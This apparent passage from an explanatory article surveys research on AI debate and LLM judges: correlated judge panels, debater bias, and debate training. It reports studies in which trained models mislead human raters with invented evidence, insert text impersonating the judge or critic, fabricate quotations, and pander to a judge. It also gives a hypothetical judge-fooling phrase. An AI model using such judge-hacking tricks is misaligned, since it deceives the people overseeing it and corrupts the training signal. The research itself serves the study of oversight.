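Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they trust the answer key. Elasky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a popular set of programming tasks. Judges endorsed 30% of the solutions marked wrong when they saw the solution alone, but 90% after debates. The researchers traced the increase to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs gave ten entries, but the test required nine. A review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

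Moral questions and matters of opinion have no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 such questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They put each question to four models several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The four models then debated one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates.

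When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in every matchup but one. The second speaker could reply to the other side's latest argument and had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time removes this advantage.

All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But models can hold false beliefs, so this advantage favours the truth only to the extent that their beliefs are true.

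In a separate comparison, GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether the analogy applies to AI systems.

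Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer to a question in about 85% of debates on it, whichever models were arguing. Most models would give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. If the debaters and the judge share a view, a debater defending its own belief is also defending the judge's, and can win with the worse argument. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs.

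The debaters also tried to please the judge. When Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's supposed view instead, but it rarely switched sides when told nothing about the judge. If debaters can choose their sides, both might choose the same one, and the judge would never hear the case against it.

Without an answer key, developers can measure how often a side wins, how consistent the judge is and how good the arguments seem. In this experiment, though, the winning side often had the lower-rated arguments. Developers can also swap the speaking order to look for bias, and ask for the judge's opinion before the debate to see whether the arguments changed it. Neither test would reveal a false belief that the judge and both debaters share.

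### Panels of similar models

Developers without an answer key might rely on agreement among several judges. But agreement is strong evidence only if the judges tend to make different mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use a formula that shows how shared mistakes limit a panel. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *ε*, the variance of the share of judges who are wrong is

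*ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions.

Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time. The variance of one judge's error is then 0.09. Averaging three judges with unrelated errors lowers the variance to 0.03, but only to 0.078 if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Even a thousand such correlated judges would leave it at about 0.072, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that the judges don't share.

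Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models as judges of whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were right. The best single judge was 89.55% accurate, and the best panel of three was 89.61%. Three judges who were each right 89% of the time and made unrelated errors would have reached about 97% by majority vote. The best panel included models from two families, so mixing families was not enough to make the errors independent. By contrast, combining several people's verdicts clearly helped in the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues.

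Some of the judges' shared mistakes may have been errors by the program that decided which solutions were right. If it misread an answer's format, every careful judge would have disagreed with it. The judges could see a reference answer, which a debate judge cannot. Without one, they might share even more mistakes, since models trained on similar text can pick up the same misconceptions.

Letting the judges discuss their verdicts made them less accurate. Groups of three criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, but no group did better than its strongest member. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. The best group of different models was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but wrong judge can persuade the others to abandon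 a right verdict, because they have little to examine when the only choice is between "correct" and "incorrect".

They think a panel chosen for having different weaknesses might do better. But to choose one, developers need to know which questions each judge gets wrong, and they can't know that for questions with no answer key.

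## Does training AI systems to persuade move them toward the truth?

A judge's measured accuracy may not last once a model trains on the judge's verdicts, even if the judge's weaknesses seldom matter at first.

Suppose a judge of mathematics solutions approves 90% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Suppose it also approves any solution that includes a sentence such as "the examiner has already confirmed this result", and one solution in a hundred includes one. A test would barely reveal this flaw, which accounts for at most one percentage point of the 20%. But if a model writes 16 solutions and submits the one the judge likes best, the chance that at least one includes the sentence is 15%. With 100 solutions the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Khan and colleagues, who picked the most persuasive of 16 arguments, would usually have missed a flaw this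 rare. Reinforcement learning could find the flaw and make the sentence more common until every solution includes it, at which point the judge would approve everything and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score without getting better at the task. If that score comes from a judge's verdict, it is also judge hacking.

### Training on human approval

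Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for reward hacking in ordinary learning from human feedback. They trained two small models, both now long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human ratings for every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human raters to supply the reward. For the stories, the substitute was a model trained either on the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges or on general user preferences. For programs, it was two easy tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

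People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 freelancers could read the text and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
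| Stories, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. Those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues used the true answers as the reward, the resulting models misled people far less often.

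However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that the model could rarely have worked out the answer, and the reward model never received the story. When they fixed one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

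The original team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to read it. This fairly represents a weak supervisor, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model in training, since scalable oversight is meant for supervising experts who would know the answer. Because the model couldn't find the truth and the reward couldn't detect it, training could improve little except persuasiveness. The experiment is therefore good evidence about that extreme case, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training resembles it.

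### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger effect when the reward came from a model's own verdicts. A small Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each grade-school math problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, and checked the results against an answer key not used in training.

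After two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and about 96% of right answers both before and after. Its approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right, with the likelihood ratio falling from about 1.5 to 1.07. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. This indicates that the problem came from the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm.

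Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. Low accuracy leaves room for a large gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy, since that gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason, they started out right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. With a Gemma model in both roles, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

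The errors fooled other judges too. A Qwen judge more than three times as large accepted 57% of wrong answers before training and 77% after, although the model had never trained against it. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, accepted 55% of the wrong ones. When the panel was used as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, which raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%.

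Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it is judging. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer, it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. In a stricter version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the other answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. When this version was used as the reward, it approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy did not improve.

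Having the judge commit to its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, but a smaller judge on programming tasks did worse when it had to commit first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. On problems it can't solve, the judge needs help from someone who can.

### Training with an opponent

In a debate, that help comes from an opponent. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated copies of itself about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not see. Training the debater on the judge's verdicts made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a lone adviser the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy.

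After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much text as before, while the advisers quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Across training stages, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. The advisers had apparently learned some tricks that suited one judge.

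Rebuttal contributed little, since judges were 77% accurate after debates and 75% after reading two one-sided cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. Because the judge couldn't see the story, longer quotations may explain much of the gain. The experimenters also assigned each debater its answer, so they could measure whether the judge improved but not whether training led the model to give better answers.

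*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026, addresses that second question. The team used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes one round of training as follows:

1. Alice, the generator, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. She is a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class.
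2. Bob, the critic, is the same model with different instructions. He reads the solution and writes a critique, usually of no more than 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads all of this and judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It gives eight separate verdicts.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's reward is the remainder.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Before penalties, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and has the same incentives as the zero-sum game in the 2018 proposal. If Bob's critique exceeds the word limit, his reward falls in proportion to the excess. A player whose response breaks the required format receives a negative reward instead.

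The team trained only the shared model and kept the judge frozen. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team compared debate with training Alice alone on the judge's verdicts and with training her on the true answers, which served as an approximate ceiling.

### Tracking the judge during training

Alice's reward can rise because her solutions are improving or because the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, the team treated the judge as a classifier and calculated its Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, at each stage:

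MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge approves, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it approves, and *FN* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

An invented example shows why the team preferred it to plain accuracy. Of Alice's 100 solutions, 75 are right at both stages:

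| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, out of 75 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Judge's accuracy | 88% | 77% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Alice's reward has risen by a quarter, although she has not improved. The judge's accuracy is 77%, only two points higher than if it approved every answer. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows how little the judge's verdicts now depend on whether an answer is right. The MCC also falls if a critic hacks the judge by getting it to reject right answers.

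When Alice trained alone, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These are the highest accuracies on problems held out from training:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
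| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the first and last rows. That is 45%, which matches the share of the gap that the team says debate recovered.

That percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it is a ratio of two small differences and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true figure for debate were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share recovered would be about 23%. The team also counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.

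The stability matters more in practice than the two extra points, because finding a peak requires an answer key. A developer without one could easily train a lone Alice well past her peak.

Slower training could explain some of the stability. The team cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But Alice and Bob seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through the run, and accuracy did not then collapse as it had for Alice alone. Slower training is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference.

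### How Alice and Bob tried to win

When Alice was alone with the judge, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

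Tricks like these can spread faster than mathematical skill. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key. The team thinks this is because a model can exploit an error in the judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some of them. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere.

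In the debates, Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm a correct solution, and early in training he often did. But his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

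Without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob has a built-in advantage because he can adapt his critique to her solution, while she has to write a solution that will withstand any critique.

Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the word limit prevents a full explanation of them. The limit also needs tuning, and the team could check whether a limit worked because it had an answer key.

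The team accepts some dishonesty from Bob because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, and Bob's job is to attack it as hard as he can. This aim is narrower than the 2018 hope that both debaters would learn honesty. The approach works only if Bob's attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than right ones.

Two further experiments tested this condition. In one, the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Bob then made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could give a rebuttal, the judge's MCC held up better, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debates with the stronger judge. A rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge. This is some evidence for the original idea that a reply protects a weak judge,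 although Alice's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

In the other experiment, the team froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from. Whatever the reason, being able to recognise the truth did not make Bob much better at persuading the judge of it.

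The team also tried two methods without an opponent. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster hacking. When Alice had to set out her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The second result is a reason to doubt that having judges check small steps would help, but it doesn't test this directly, since the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution.

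### Why similar experiments disagree

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this grew worse over time.

Alice can improve while her judge deteriorates because she learns from the difference between how the judge treats right and wrong answers. Suppose Bob's objections lead the judge to reject 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most right answers, but a right answer earns Alice an average reward of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers. If Bob becomes so effective that the judge rejects 99% of both, the difference disappears and Alice has nothing to learn from. The DeepMind trials without a word limit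 may have ended in something like this second case.

The DeepMind team thinks the difficulty of the problems explains part of the difference. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. The DeepMind team believes this is why Wells and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from learning to reason briefly. When most solutions are already right, a critic also has few real errors to find and more reason to invent some. In the DeepMind experiment, there was plenty of room to improve at both solving the problems and criticising the solutions.

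The strength of the judge and the limits on the critic probably also matter. DeepMind's Bob behaved much like Wells and colleagues' critic when the judge was weakened, and it dominated the debate when it could write without a length limit.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment found in 2026 that a critic helped but that optimising the critic added little. They selected from many sampled outputs instead of training the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely the solution's author was to win each exchange. The researchers imitated training the generator, which writes the solutions, by choosing the solutions with the best chances. They imitated training the critic by choosing the critiques that lowered those chances most.

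On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed that drop, and picking the most damaging of ten critiques made essentially no further difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result. In DeepMind's preliminary trials, critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, and the team concluded that training both sides together is essential. Different methods could explain the disagreement. Arcadia searched for the best critique of each solution separately, so it couldn't discover a habit that works across many questions, such as writing at great length. It also didn't let a generator learn over time how to get past a fixed critic.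 The experiment would therefore tend to miss both the main danger of training a critic and one of the main benefits. The main results also cover only 28 questions, and Arcadia acknowledges that its method can't detect small gains from a better critic.

| Experiment | Task | Limits on the critic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, main runs | Mathematics, much room to improve | Up to 150 words | Accuracy rose and the judge held up |
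| DeepMind, early trials | Mathematics | No word limit | The critic won by length and accuracy collapsed |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier mathematics, mostly solved at the start | Restricted reasoning | Accuracy rose while the critic hacked the judge |
| Arcadia | Programs, proofs and puzzles | Selection of critiques, no training | A critic often helped, but optimising it added little |

These experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most, but in all of them the benefit depends on the critic having accurate information to give the judge. In work that involved no training, Elasky and colleagues similarly found that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge does.

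Matching the rewards to a theorem does not guarantee success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to implement prover-estimator debate on tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Questions without an answer key

Mathematics is a more favourable test of debate training than open-ended research or summarising a long record of an AI agent's work, because the answer is definite and the judge can often work it out. DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, so it had an independent check on both Alice and Bob. A judge deciding which of two research plans is more promising has no such check.

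Mathematics may be harder in one respect. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. Even if Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem. On a task where the reasoning itself counts, pointing out one serious flaw could be enough to decide the verdict.

Developers would also struggle to notice when training was going wrong. Suppose Alice's reward falls during a debate about research plans. Her plans may be getting worse, Bob may be getting better at finding real faults, or he may have learned to hack the judge. In mathematics, developers can use the answer key to tell which explanation is right. Without one, they would have to read transcripts, and the arguments that persuaded the judge might persuade them too.

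The DeepMind team doubts that a more intelligent judge would solve the problem. It suspects that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents this. Debate prevented this in the main mathematics runs, but only with a limit on the critic.

For tasks without an answer key, the team suggests training with small models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that also fool the stronger one. In Zhou's experiment, many of the errors that fooled the small judge also fooled a larger one.
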